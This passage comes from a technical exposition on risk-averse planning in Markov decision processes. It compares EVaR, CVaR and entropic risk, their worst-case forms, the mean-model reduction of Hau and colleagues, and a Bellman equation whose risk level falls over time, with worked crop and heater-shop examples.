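The second equality comes from searching over αc in place of α. In dollars, the crop's EVaR is 1,000 times as large, and the best α is one-thousandth as large. The same search helps the company with 100 fields, whose EVaR at β = 0.9 is about 897, reached near α = 0.08.

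CVaR has a similar derivation, which Petrik sets out side by side with this one. In place of the exponential it uses the function max(z − X, 0)/(z − t) for some z > t, which is also at least 1 whenever X ≤ t. With z = t + 1/α this function becomes max(1 + α(t − X), 0). The exponential is never below it, because exp(y) ≥ 1 + y for every y. A higher function has a higher expectation, so the planner must lower t further to bring that expectation down to 1 − β. Hence

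EVaR^β[X] ≤ CVaR^β[X] ≤ VaR^β[X].

### How cautious EVaR is

The gaps between the three measures can be large, as they are for the crop:

| β | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 5.48 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.72 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 |
| 0.94 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.9, a farmer who maximizes EVaR would give up a 95% chance of 10 for a certain payment of 2, which few people would call sensible. A farmer who maximizes CVaR at the same level would also be cautious, but would reject a payment below 5. For EVaR to give a value of 5, β would have to be about 0.56. Both measures range from the expectation to the worst case as β increases from 0 to 1, which makes EVaR much easier to interpret than ERM. But a planner who is used to CVaR at 0.9 should not use the same level for EVaR.

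Both measures reach the worst outcome at the same β. According to the documentation of skfolio, a software library for portfolio optimization, EVaR equals the largest loss once that loss has a probability of at least 1 − β. For the crop, this happens at β = 0.95.

A return with only two values is a hard case for EVaR. For a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the crop, VaR at β = 0.9 would be 6.71, CVaR 5.68 and EVaR 4.82. The total from the company's 100 fields has a VaR of 920, close to its EVaR of 897. Marthe and colleagues observe that exponential bounds of this kind are more accurate for distributions with light tails, and they expect the bounds to be tighter in MDPs with rich reward signals. EVaR should therefore be less conservative for a long run with many small rewards than for a single decision with one possible disaster, though people who ask for a risk-averse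 plan often have the single disaster in mind.

### Worst-case forms

In the worst-case forms of ERM and EVaR, an adversary replaces the original distribution P with another distribution Q. The size of this change is the KL divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ log(Q(X)/P(X)) ].

For ERM, the adversary pays for the move:

ERM^α[X] = min over Q of ( E_Q[X] + (1/α) · KL(Q‖P) ).

To prove this, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each probability P(x) by exp(−αx) and then rescales so that the total is 1. Writing out KL(Q‖Q*) and dividing by α gives

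E_Q[X] + (1/α) · KL(Q‖P) = ERM^α[X] + (1/α) · KL(Q‖Q*).

A divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions agree, so the minimum is ERM^α[X] and Q* attains it. For the crop at α = 0.5, Q* raises the chance of failure from 5% to 88.7%. Under Q*, the expected return drops to 1.13 and the penalty is 4.62, so they total 5.75.

For EVaR, the adversary moves free of charge within a fixed budget:

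EVaR^β[X] = min of E_Q[X] over all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ −log(1−β).

This follows from the definition. Inserting the worst-case form of ERM turns the expression inside the supremum into

min over Q of ( E_Q[X] + (1/α) · ( KL(Q‖P) + log(1−β) ) ),

which is the Lagrangian of the constrained problem, with 1/α as the price of exceeding the budget. At β = 0.9 the budget is 2.303. The ERM adversary at α = 0.5 uses 2.308, just above it, which explains why the best α was so close to 0.5.

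At this level, the CVaR adversary can multiply probabilities by at most 10, so it can raise the chance of failure from 5% to at most 50%. EVaR limits the average of log(Q/P) rather than its largest value, so its adversary can raise the chance of failure to 88.5%.

The worst-case form also explains why EVaR is coherent. Its set of distributions does not depend on X, and each E_Q[X] is linear in X, so doubling X doubles the minimum, and the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima. Doubling X does not generally double ERM, because the penalty stays the same.

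As with CVaR, the tower property fails for EVaR because a step-by-step calculation would renew the budget at every step. In the example with the mid-season forecast, an adversary uses log 4 = 1.39 to make a bad forecast certain, then log 5 = 1.61 to make failure certain after it. Each change is within the budget of 2.303, so EVaR computed in two steps is 0. Together they use 3.00, which exceeds the single budget for the total return. A cleverer calculation cannot restore the tower property, because Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem shows that the only coherent measures with that property are the expectation and the worst case.

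| Measure | Law invariance | Tower property | Positive homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation, worst case | yes | yes | yes |
| ERM | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR, EVaR | yes | no | yes |
| CVaR applied step by step | no | yes | yes |

### Outcomes with zero probability

The adversaries for ERM and EVaR cannot use an outcome that is impossible under P, because the KL divergence would then be infinite.

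Suppose a new disease could ruin the field and cost the farmer 100. If he gives this a probability of one in a million, the crop's ERM at α = 0.5 falls from 5.75 to about −72. If he gives it a probability of zero, ERM stays at 5.75, even if the loss were a billion. CVaR, VaR and every other law-invariant measure are also unaffected by such a loss, because an outcome with probability zero is not part of the distribution of the return.

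Whether this matters depends on where P comes from. A Dirichlet prior with positive parameters gives every listed outcome a positive probability in the mean model. Observed frequencies give zero probability to any outcome that has not happened yet. A posterior over a few candidate models gives zero probability to any outcome that is impossible under all of them, and no prior over the listed outcomes gives any probability to an unlisted one.

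In August 2026, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, proposed replacing the KL divergence in EVaR with the Wasserstein distance W₁. This is the least cost of rearranging P into Q, where moving probability from one state to another costs the amount moved times the distance d between the states. In terms of rewards, their measure is

WEVaR_ε[X] = min of E_Q[X] over all Q with W₁(Q, P) ≤ ε.

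An impossible state is now merely some distance away. The measure is coherent, and like EVaR it reduces to a search over one number, here a transport price λ:

WEVaR_ε[X] = sup over λ ≥ 0 of ( E_P[ min over s′ of ( X(s′) + λ · d(S, s′) ) ] − λε ),

where S is the random state under P and X(s′) is the return in state s′. For small ε the result is often just the mean minus ε times the steepest change in return per unit of distance.

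In the crop example, a good harvest, a failed crop and a ruined field lie in a row, one unit apart. With ε = 0.05, the adversary moves the 5% chance of failure to the ruined field, and the value is 9.5 − 0.05 · 100 = 4.5. If the loss from ruin is 1,000 instead of 100, the value is −40.5. EVaR is 1.15 in both cases. Ganguly and Křetínský ran a similar numerical test, raising the loss in a zero-probability disaster from 50 to 1,000. EVaR did not change, while the Wasserstein measure changed by 807.5.

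The companion paper *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) compares three adversaries on a transition with an expected value of 57.5 and a catastrophic outcome of probability zero. With a radius of 0.25, the KL adversary lowers the value to −3.4 but leaves the catastrophe at probability zero. An adversary limited by total variation, which measures how much probability moves but not how far, lowers it to −217.5, and the Wasserstein adversary lowers it to −345. The last two figures do not rank the methods, because a radius of 0.25 means something different for each distance. They do show that the Wasserstein distance is not the only one that lets an adversary give the catastrophe some probability.

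The new measure requires the modeller to choose how far a failed crop is from a ruined field. Doubling all distances while keeping ε fixed halves the probability the adversary can move, so the choice of units matters here too. With only two states, the measure equals a CVaR. For the crop without the ruined field, ε = 0.05 gives 9, which is CVaR at β = 0.5. The companion paper shows that this equivalence fails with three or more states.

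Both papers also make ε proportional to the entropy of the planner's belief about hidden conditions, so ε shrinks as he learns. Once he is certain, ε is 0 and the measure equals the expectation. A planner who is certain but wrong therefore has no protection, which is the situation Ganguly and Křetínský raise as an objection to EVaR.

A further difficulty is that the Wasserstein agent in their own worked example chooses as a risk-neutral agent would. The agent can sprint across a bridge, for a total of 99 if conditions are benign and −1,001 if they are not, or crawl across for a certain 80. The Wasserstein agent starts to sprint once the probability of benign conditions passes 0.983. A risk-neutral agent would switch at the same point, because 1,100 times that probability minus 1,001 then exceeds 80. Although crawling is safe under both conditions, the adversary can move as much probability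 to the fall when the agent crawls as when it sprints. Near the switch, the adversary therefore lowers the values of both actions equally, which leaves the choice unchanged.

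## The joint objective and its reduction to the average model

Hau and colleagues took the soft-robust objective and replaced its inner expectation with the risk measure that already acts on the models:

max over π of ψ[ ψ[R^π | P] ].

The inner ψ measures the risk of the return within one model, and the outer ψ measures the risk of those values across models. With ERM in both places, the tower property merges the two:

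ERM^α[ ERM^α[R^π | P] ] = ERM^α[R^π].

The single ERM on the right-hand side covers variation in the return both from not knowing the model and from differences between runs within a model.

Suppose the heater shop has a full shelf on the last day, and the demand pattern is normal with probability 3/4 and slow with probability 1/4. At α = 0.5, the ERM of the day's takings is 1.38 under the normal pattern and 0.71 under the slow one, and the ERM of these two values is 1.19. The soft-robust planner valued the same shelf at 5.75 because it applied ERM only to the models and so ignored the risk of a day without sales.

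The joint objective also gets both of the farmer's earlier decisions right. He signs the fixed-price contract, as he did when ERM covered only the outcomes. He pays for the treatment worth 5 because the cheap pesticide's ERM, which now includes the 10% chance of resistant pests, is about −95.

The tower property holds for any two random variables, so we can merge the two ERMs whether the model is resampled during a run or stays fixed.

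For most other risk measures, including EVaR, ψ[ψ[R^π | P]] and ψ[R^π] are different objectives. Hau and colleagues apply EVaR once, to the total return, rather than nesting it. Their entropic risk and EVaR objectives therefore both have the form ψ[R^π], where the return is random because both the outcomes and the model are uncertain.

### Summing out the model

Even with the two ERMs merged, the return still depends on an unknown model. Hau and colleagues remove this dependence with a second result, which does require resampling.

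Consider one step from a given state and action. Suppose there are finitely many possible models, numbered ω, with posterior probabilities f(ω), and let p_ω(s′) be the probability of reaching s′ under model ω. The step has two stages, first a draw of the model and then a draw of the next state, so the pair (ω, s′) has probability f(ω) · p_ω(s′). Now let X be a quantity that depends on the next state but not on which model produced it. Then

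E[exp(−αX)] = Σ over ω and s′ of f(ω) · p_ω(s′) · exp(−αX(s′))
= Σ over s′ of ( Σ over ω of f(ω) · p_ω(s′) ) · exp(−αX(s′))
= Σ over s′ of p̄(s′) · exp(−αX(s′)).

The inner sum in the second line is the mean model p̄ by definition. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/α gives the same ERM as a single draw of the next state from p̄.

In the shop, averaging the two patterns gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.275 and 0.175 for selling zero, one and two heaters. The ERM of the takings under these probabilities is again 1.19, and computing it this way requires no calculation for the separate patterns.

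The proof depends on X being the same for every ω. In a planning problem, X is today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state. The condition holds if the model is drawn independently each day, because today's draw then doesn't affect that value. If the model is fixed, the condition fails over several steps, because the model that produced the next state also governs everything after it. Unknown rewards would break the condition too. For example, if a heater is equally likely to sell for 0 or 20, a cautious planner can't treat its price as 10.

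Hau and colleagues apply this lemma at every step of a Bellman equation and conclude that, for every Markov policy,

ERM^α[ ERM^α[R^π | P] ] = ERM^α[R^π | P = p̄].

The joint problem is therefore an ordinary risk-averse MDP whose transition probabilities are those of the mean model.

There is also a direct way to see this. Write P_t for the model at step t. For a given sequence of states and actions, the probability that the states follow one another in that way is

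E[ P₀(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · P₁(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … ] = p̄(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p̄(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations because the draws at different steps are independent. Every run therefore has the same probability as under the mean model, so the return has the same distribution. The posteriors for different state-action pairs don't have to be independent, since a run uses only one pair at each step.

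This argument doesn't depend on ERM, so it covers every law-invariant risk measure of the total return. Hau and colleagues remark that their lemma would extend to CVaR and some related measures. After the reduction, dynamic programming can solve the ERM problem on the mean model, but the CVaR problem is still hard even though the model is known.

With resampling, the planner also learns nothing during a run. Even after ten days without a sale, the probability of a slow pattern tomorrow is still 1/4, because tomorrow's draw is independent of the earlier ones. This suits a shop whose demand is slow whenever a rival across the street opens, if the rival decides at random each morning, but not a shop whose demand pattern is fixed and unknown only because its sales record is short.

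For infinite horizons, Hau and colleagues also assume a single transition function P with P = P_t at every step. Taken literally, this is the fixed model, which seems at odds with the assumption above. However, their algorithm only needs the mean model to stay the same over time, and independent draws from an unchanging posterior ensure that.

### Two posteriors with the same mean

Suppose an attempt earns 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One planner knows that the probability of success is 0.7. Another thinks it is either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.7, so both planners have the same mean model.

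At α = 0.5, the first planner's ERM is

−2 · log(0.3 + 0.7 · e⁻⁵) = 2.38.

The second planner gets 4.49 if the probability is 0.9 and 1.37 if it is 0.5. To combine them with ERM, he averages the expressions inside the two logarithms:

−2 · log( 0.5 · (0.1 + 0.9 · e⁻⁵) + 0.5 · (0.5 + 0.5 · e⁻⁵) ) = 2.38.

The bracket again comes to 0.3 + 0.7 · e⁻⁵. A single attempt can only succeed or fail, and for both planners it fails 30% of the time. Under resampling, the same holds for any number of attempts, because each attempt has its own draw and fails with probability 0.3 whatever happened before.

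Other objectives treat the two planners differently:

| Objective | Success probability 0.7 | Success probability 0.9 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 7 | 7 |
| ERM over models of the average return (α = 0.5) | 7 | 6.13 |
| ERM of the return (α = 0.5) | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| CVaR of the return (β = 0.5) | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR over models of the CVaR within each model (β = 0.5) | 4 | 0 |

The soft-robust objective in the second row accounts for the second planner's doubt but not for the 30% chance of failure that both planners face. The last two rows show how much nesting changes the value of a measure without the tower property. CVaR is 8 in one model and 0 in the other. Applying CVaR again across the models keeps only the worse half and gives 0, while CVaR of the return itself is 4.

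### Why an expectation inside ERM does not collapse

Surprisingly, planning against both random outcomes and model error seems to be easier than planning against only one of them. The reason is the order in which a step-by-step calculation has to deal with models and states.

Suppose the model is resampled at each of two steps, so that the first model is drawn, then the first state, then the second model, then the second state. Working backwards, a planner who is averse to model error but neutral to outcomes would average over the second state, apply ERM to the second model, average over the first state, and apply ERM to the first model. But the soft-robust objective, ERM^α[E[R^π | P]], averages over both states before applying ERM to both models. The two calculations differ because swapping the ERM over the second model with the average over the first state changes the result.

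For example, suppose a run leads to a north field or a south field with equal, known probability. In either field, one attempt earns 10 if it succeeds, and the success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The ERM over models of the average return is 6.13 in each field, so the step-by-step calculation also gives 6.13 at the start.

The soft-robust objective itself does give 6.13 if the two fields always have the same success probability, since the average return is then 9 or 5. If their success probabilities are independent, the average return is 9 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/2 and 5 with probability 1/4, and the value is 6.52. Each run visits only one field, but the average return within a model covers both, so a high success probability in one field can offset a low one in the other. The value at the start therefore depends on how the two unknown success probabilities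 are related, which a single number per field cannot capture.

The joint ERM is 2.38 in both cases. A planner who applies ERM to both models and states uses the same operation for each, so the tower property lets him take the steps in any order.

Using the same operation over models and outcomes simplifies the problem. Aversion to random outcomes helps only because it makes the operation over outcomes match the one over models. Taking expectations over both works equally well and gives an ordinary risk-neutral MDP on the mean model.

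Benyamine and colleagues generalize the negative result for objectives that average over outcomes. If the risk measure over models is law invariant and meets their monotonicity condition, only the worst case, the best case and the expectation are compatible with an ordinary Bellman equation, which rules out ERM at a finite positive α. The theorem doesn't cover the joint objective, because that objective doesn't average over outcomes.

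### What the reduction gains

The planner can average the sampled models once, even if there are a thousand of them, and then discard them. Any algorithm for ERM in a known MDP can then solve the average model.

Hau and colleagues compare the computational difficulty of their objective with that of earlier ones. Some of the contrast in their comparison comes from resampling alone. When the planner takes expectations over both models and outcomes, for instance, the problem is NP-hard with a fixed model, but dynamic programming solves it efficiently with a resampled one. A fairer comparison keeps to resampled models:

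| Over models | Over outcomes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Expectation | polynomial time |
| Worst case | Expectation | polynomial time |
| CVaR | Expectation | NP-hard |
| ERM | Expectation | not known |
| ERM | ERM | polynomial time |

For the joint objective, "polynomial time" refers to finding a policy within a chosen error of the best one when the discount factor and the range of rewards are fixed. The closest alternative applies ERM over models and an expectation over outcomes. Hau and colleagues left open how hard this alternative is to solve, and Benyamine and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2026. The evidence therefore shows that the joint objective is easy to solve, but not that the alternative is hard.

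### What the width of the posterior no longer does

Because of this reduction, the posterior affects the joint objective only through its mean, so its width doesn't matter. If the shop had ten times the evidence but the same mean model, the recommended orders would not change at any risk level. In this respect, the framework is less sensitive to uncertainty about the model than earlier soft-robust methods, even though it is meant to guard against model error.

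Scarce data can still make the planner more careful by shifting the mean model. Suppose a field earns 10 in a normal season and nothing if a frost comes, and the farmer starts with a flat prior on the probability of frost. After 8 seasons without frost, the mean model gives frost a probability of 1/10, and the field's ERM at α = 0.5 is 4.49. After 98 such seasons, the probability is 1/100 and the ERM is 8.19. A planner who relied on observed frequencies would have valued the field at 10 in both cases. The protection comes from the prior, whose effect ERM amplifies. A prior that gave frost very little weight would have provided much less protection.

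If the model really changes at random from step to step, ignoring the width is correct. A single attempt whose success probability is drawn as 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance succeeds exactly as often as one with a known probability of 0.7, so someone who cares only about the distribution of the return has no reason to prefer either. Many people do prefer known odds to unknown odds with the same average, but the joint objective can represent that preference only if the planner uses a higher risk level for the models than for the outcomes.

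Most planners with a short record believe there is one true model that they haven't identified, but the joint objective assumes the model is resampled at every step. Hau and colleagues say they chose resampling because it is easier to optimize and is a step toward handling fixed models, which they left to future work. With resampling, the uncertainty they call epistemic behaves like additional randomness in the outcomes, and the joint objective accounts for it only as the mean model does.

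### From preprint to conference paper

The joint framework dates from a preprint that Hau and colleagues posted on 9 September 2022 and revised five days later. The preprint's online record lists the 2023 conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS) as the place of publication, but the paper published there has a different title and a narrower subject. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) assumes one known set of transition probabilities and has no posterior, soft-robust objective or mean-model result. Russel, the preprint's fourth author, appears only in the conference paper's acknowledgements.

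The conference paper keeps the parts about random outcomes: the tower property of ERM, the rule for scaling its risk level, the Bellman equations and the method for EVaR. It also swaps the symbols, so that β is the risk level of ERM and α is the confidence level of EVaR.

Replacing the known transition probabilities with the mean model recovers the preprint's joint results if the model is resampled, so little is lost mathematically. But the peer-reviewed paper supports only the claims about risk aversion in a known MDP. The claim that the same method also handles model uncertainty depends on the resampling assumption and on the preprint, whose proof is short enough to check by hand.

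## Dynamic programming with a risk level that falls over time

Once the mean model has replaced the posterior, discounting is the main obstacle to a Bellman equation for ERM, because moving the discount factor γ outside ERM requires changing the risk level. Hau and colleagues therefore start with risk level α and multiply it by γ at every step, which gives αγ^t at step t.

### Deriving the Bellman equation

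Let G_t be the return from step t onwards, with the reward at step t counted in full, so that G_t = r_t + γG_(t+1). The value of a policy at step t is

v_t(s) = ERM^(αγ^t)[ G_t | S_t = s ].

At t = 0 this is the ERM of the whole return at level α, which is what the planner wants to maximize. Suppose the policy takes action a in state s. Then, with everything conditional on the current state,

v_t(s) = ERM^(αγ^t)[ r(s, a) + γG_(t+1) ]
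= r(s, a) + ERM^(αγ^t)[ γG_(t+1) ]  (translation invariance)
= r(s, a) + ERM^(αγ^t)[ ERM^(αγ^t)[ γG_(t+1) | S′ ] ]  (tower property)
= r(s, a) + ERM^(αγ^t)[ γ · ERM^(αγ^(t+1))[ G_(t+1) | S′ ] ]  (scaling rule)
= ERM^(αγ^t)[ r(s, a) + γ v_(t+1)(S′) ].

The tower property requires the inner and outer ERMs to have the same risk level, as they do in the third line. The scaling rule then takes γ out of the inner ERM, which lowers the inner risk level to αγ^(t+1), the level in the definition of v_(t+1).

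ERM is monotone, so a higher value for tomorrow's state never makes today's value lower. The planner can therefore choose the best continuation for each state separately, and the optimal values satisfy

v_t(s) = max over a of ERM^(αγ^t)[ r(s, a) + γ v_(t+1)(S′) ],

where S′ follows the mean model. With a finite horizon T, the calculation starts from v_T = 0 and works backwards. At α = 0 this is the ordinary Bellman equation, and at γ = 1 the risk level never changes.

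In the heater shop example with two days left, an empty shelf and γ = 0.9, the risk-neutral plan was to order two heaters on the first day. With α = 0.1, the risk level is 0.1 on the first day and 0.09 on the last. On the last morning, a stock of two is worth 4.70, a stock of one 3.91 and an empty shelf 0.91, since ordering one heater is still worthwhile. If the shop orders one heater on the first morning, it is equally likely to end up with 0.9 · 3.91 = 3.52 (no sale) or 10 + 0.9 · 0.91 = 10.82 (a sale). The ERM of these two amounts at level 0.1 is 6.52, which leaves 3.52 after the heater's cost of 3. Ordering two heaters leaves only 2.44, so the risk-averse shop orders one.

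Computing the ERM directly from the total return gives the same value. Under the cautious plan, the four possible returns are −3, 4.3, 6 and 13.3, each with probability 1/4, and their ERM at level 0.1 is 3.52. A planner who used level 0.1 on both days would get 3.42 instead of the correct 3.52.

### What the falling level means

It may look as though the planner cares less and less about risk. In fact his attitude stays the same, and only the unit changes. Multiply the value at step t by γ^t to express it in today's terms, and call the result u_t. The scaling rule turns the Bellman equation into

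u_t(s) = max over a of ERM^α[ γ^t r(s, a) + u_(t+1)(S′) ],

with the original α at every step. A gamble on 1 or 0 at step 20 is, seen from today, a gamble on 0.12 or 0. Someone with exponential utility is nearly neutral towards stakes that small, and the level αγ^t says the same thing in the units of step 20.

This also means that a planner with a low risk level still cares about late disasters. With α = 2 and γ = 0.9, the level at step 40 is only 0.03. An even gamble between 1 and 0 then has an ERM of 0.496, close to its mean of 0.5. But a 1% chance of losing 1,000 has a mean of −10 and an ERM of about −844. The planner's caution depends on the size of the stake multiplied by αγ^t, so a large enough loss can offset any given amount of discounting.

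### Why a deterministic Markov policy suffices

Hau and colleagues prove that no history-dependent or randomized policy beats the best deterministic Markov policy. The best value after any history depends only on the time step and the current state, for two reasons. Past rewards are constants, so by translation invariance they add the same amount to the value of every option. And because the model is resampled at every step, once the current state is known, the past gives no further information about what comes next.

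Choosing between actions at random gives no higher ERM than taking the best one. Suppose two actions have ERM values of 3 and 5 and the planner tosses a coin to choose between them. By the tower property, the value of the toss is the ERM of a lottery between 3 and 5. This is at most 5, so the planner does at least as well by taking the second action.

Hau and colleagues call the existence of a deterministic optimum surprising, because many risk-averse and soft-robust formulations require randomization. Suppose two models are equally likely. Action a earns 10 in the first model and 0 in the second, and action b does the opposite. A robust planner who judges each choice by its lowest average return across the models values either action at 0 and a coin toss between them at 5, so he prefers to toss. The joint objective also counts the coin toss as a source of risk. Whether the planner takes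 a, takes b or tosses, he earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, so at α = 0.5 all three choices are worth 1.37.

The optimal policy generally depends on the time step, even when the horizon is infinite, because the risk level falls over time. In an ordinary discounted MDP, the problem from step 9 onwards is the same as the problem from step 0, so the same actions are best.

### A sure reward or a gamble

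Suppose that at every step, forever, a planner chooses between a certain 0.4 and a fair gamble on 1 or 0. Let α = 2 and γ = 0.9. His choice doesn't affect later steps, so he only has to compare 0.4 with the ERM of the gamble at the current level, which is

−(1/(αγ^t)) · log( (1 + exp(−αγ^t)) / 2 ).

| Step t | Risk level αγ^t | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.283 | 0.4 for sure |
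| 4 | 1.31 | 0.347 | 0.4 for sure |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.396 | 0.4 for sure |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.405 | gamble |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.470 | gamble |

The gamble is worth 0.4 at a risk level of about 0.82. The planner therefore takes the sure reward from step 0 to step 8 and gambles from step 9 onwards. At the start, this plan has an ERM of 4.19. Taking the sure reward forever is worth 4.00, and gambling forever is worth 3.79, so the best stationary policy is worth about 0.19 less than this plan.

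Suppose the planner reaches step 9 and replans, again with α = 2. His preferences and options are the same as at step 0, so he takes the sure reward and puts off gambling until step 18. If he replans at every step, he never gambles, and by his original measure he gets 4.00 instead of 4.19.

The Bellman equation itself is consistent, so a planner who continues with the level 0.77 at step 9 will find that the original plan is still the best one. The conflict comes from resetting the level to 2, which treats a reward at step 9 as if it mattered as much as a reward at step 0 did. People often do this in practice. For example, a farmer who replans every spring with the same software and settings resets the level each time, and he will be more cautious than his first plan called for. To carry out the original plan, he has to store either the whole table of actions or the current risk level.

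### An infinite horizon

With an infinite horizon there is no last step from which to work backwards. The simplest remedy is to stop planning at some step T′ and do anything at all after that. Hau and colleagues improve on this by using the fact that the risk level approaches 0, so that a risk-neutral plan becomes nearly optimal. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a planning horizon T′.
2. Solve the ordinary risk-neutral problem on the mean model. This gives a value v_∞(s) for every state and a stationary policy π_∞.
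3. Set the value at step T′ to v_∞.
4. Work backwards from step T′ − 1 to step 0 with the time-dependent Bellman equation, and record the best action for each state and step.
5. Follow the recorded actions until step T′, and π_∞ from then on.

How much this can lose follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables. If X lies in an interval of width w, then for every number λ

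E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp( λE[X] + λ²w²/8 ).

Setting λ = −α, taking logarithms and dividing by −α gives the bound on ERM mentioned earlier,

E[X] − αw²/8 ≤ ERM^α[X] ≤ E[X],

where the upper bound is Jensen's inequality. Let Δr be the difference between the largest and the smallest reward. The return from any step onwards then lies in an interval of width Δr/(1−γ). At step T′ the risk level is αγ^(T′), so for every policy the ERM value is below the risk-neutral value by at most

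e = αγ^(T′)(Δr)² / (8(1−γ)²).

The optimal value at step T′ thus cannot exceed v_∞, and π_∞ achieves at least v_∞ − e. Switching to the risk-neutral policy therefore lowers the value at step T′ by at most e.

Next, carry this error back to the start. If all of tomorrow's values rise by a constant c, today's values rise by exactly γc, because ERM is translation invariant, and the best actions stay the same. After T′ steps backwards, an error of e has shrunk to γ^(T′)e. The loss at the start is therefore at most

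α(Δr)²γ^(2T′) / (8(1−γ)²).

The exponent is 2T′ because discounting reduces both the risk level at step T′ and the weight at step 0 of any error made after T′.

With Δr = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 12.5 · 0.9^(2T′), so a tolerance of 0.01 needs T′ = 34. If the planner instead acts arbitrarily after step T′, as plain truncation allows, the bound is γ^(T′)Δr/(1−γ), or 10 · 0.9^(T′), and the same tolerance needs T′ = 66. Hau and colleagues say that plain truncation needs a horizon at least twice as long. That is roughly right at moderate risk levels, but the saving shrinks as α grows, because only the first bound contains α. At α = 100 the horizons are 56 and 66, and at α = 1,000 the first bound is no better than the one for truncation.

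Someone who implements the method should take the formula for T′ from the conference paper's appendix. For a tolerance of δ and a return of width w, the condition is

T′ ≥ log( 8δ/(αw²) ) / (2 log γ).

The main text of the same paper has log δ where log γ should be. Using log δ in the example above would give a planning horizon of a single step.

The required horizon grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, and each backward step takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary value iteration, on the order of S²A operations for S states and A actions. The algorithm adds only the time step to the state, whereas the usual methods for CVaR add a continuous variable.

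The bound can be very loose. In the choice between 0.4 and a gamble, T′ = 9 already gives the optimal plan, since a risk-neutral planner would gamble forever, but the bound for α = 2 allows a loss of 3.75. Hau and colleagues suggest a tighter check that uses the computed values. Because v_∞ is an upper bound on the true value at step T′, working backwards from it gives an upper bound at step 0, which is 4.39 here. Evaluating the actual plan gives 4.19, which proves without Hoeffding's lemma that the plan is within 0.20 of the best possible.

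The lemma also shows that in a finite MDP the optimal plan eventually uses only actions that a risk-neutral planner could also choose, so risk aversion can only break ties between them. If an action is worse than the risk-neutral optimum by some margin d, following π_∞ is guaranteed to be better than taking that action once αγ^t(Δr)²/(8(1−γ)²) falls below d.

### Recursive entropic risk

Many researchers avoid the time-dependent policy by keeping the risk level constant. In recursive entropic risk, the value of a state solves

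v(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ · ERM^α[v(S′)] ).

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, show that value iteration converges to the equation's only solution, as in the risk-neutral case, and that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. (The constant-level method that Hau and colleagues use for comparison puts γ inside the ERM. By the scaling rule, that is the same equation with αγ in place of α.)

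Using a constant risk level at every step changes the objective, because it amounts to a level that rises over time when values are discounted to the start. Applying ERM^α to the value of a state at step t + 1 is equivalent to applying ERM with level α/γ^(t+1) to that value discounted to the start. At γ = 0.9, the planner is about ten times as averse to a gamble 22 steps away as to one of equal present value today. A planner who applies level 2 at every step always chooses the sure reward of 0.4 over the gamble, as does the planner who keeps restarting.

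Recursive entropic risk also isn't law invariant when γ is below 1. Suppose a crop pays 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, two steps from now, and let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Under recursive entropic risk, the crop is worth 5.05 if the farmer learns the result during the first step, but 4.66 if he learns it only during the second, so he would pay to learn the result early even though he can't act on it. The ERM of the discounted return is 5.42 in both cases.

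Mortensen and Talebi regard the two objectives as separate modelling choices. They concede that the risk of the total return is often easier to interpret, but they argue for the recursive version because a policy can control the risk of the whole run and still pass through dangerous states, which may be unacceptable in a safety-critical application. Recursive risk discourages entering such states at every step, which they say can be desirable or overly conservative, depending on the application. The example of the restarting farmer provides another argument for recursive risk. If a planner will reset his risk level every year anyway, a stationary policy at least describes what he will keep doing, although in larger problems a policy that repeatedly restarts the ERM of the total return may differ from the recursive one.

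Mortensen and Talebi add that the total-return version has no obvious optimality equation and that its policies may be inconsistent over time. For ERM, however, an optimality equation exists once the state includes the date, and the policies are inconsistent only if the planner resets α.

#### The penalized worst case

Recursive entropic risk has a close connection to robustness. Zhang, Hu and Li, in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, prove that a recursive risk-averse MDP has the same values as a problem in which an adversary changes the transition probabilities and pays a penalty for doing so. In the entropic case, the value of a policy is

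v(s) = min over p̂ of E_p̂[ Σ γ^t ( r_t + (γ/α) · KL(p̂_t‖p_t) ) ],

where p_t is the original distribution of the next state and p̂_t is the adversary's replacement. They call this problem "soft robust" in the term's other sense, a penalized departure from one reference model, so there is no posterior in it.

The two entropic objectives also differ in how their worst-case forms penalize the adversary. For the ERM of the total return, the penalty is 1/α per unit of KL divergence at every time step. For the recursive version, the penalty discounted to the present is γ^(t+1)/α per unit, so the adversary can distort the distant future with almost no penalty. Future rewards shrink at about the same rate, so the adversary remains equally harmful at every step and the recursive planner never becomes less risk-averse.

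Because of this equivalence, Zhang and colleagues can adapt policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments, and bound the number of iterations they need. They also consider learning from a fixed set of recorded transitions. ERM is the logarithm of an expectation, so averaging over samples doesn't directly estimate it. They therefore learn the expectation of exp(−α · value) for each state and action, which can be estimated from samples, and then take the logarithm.

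#### How much data it takes

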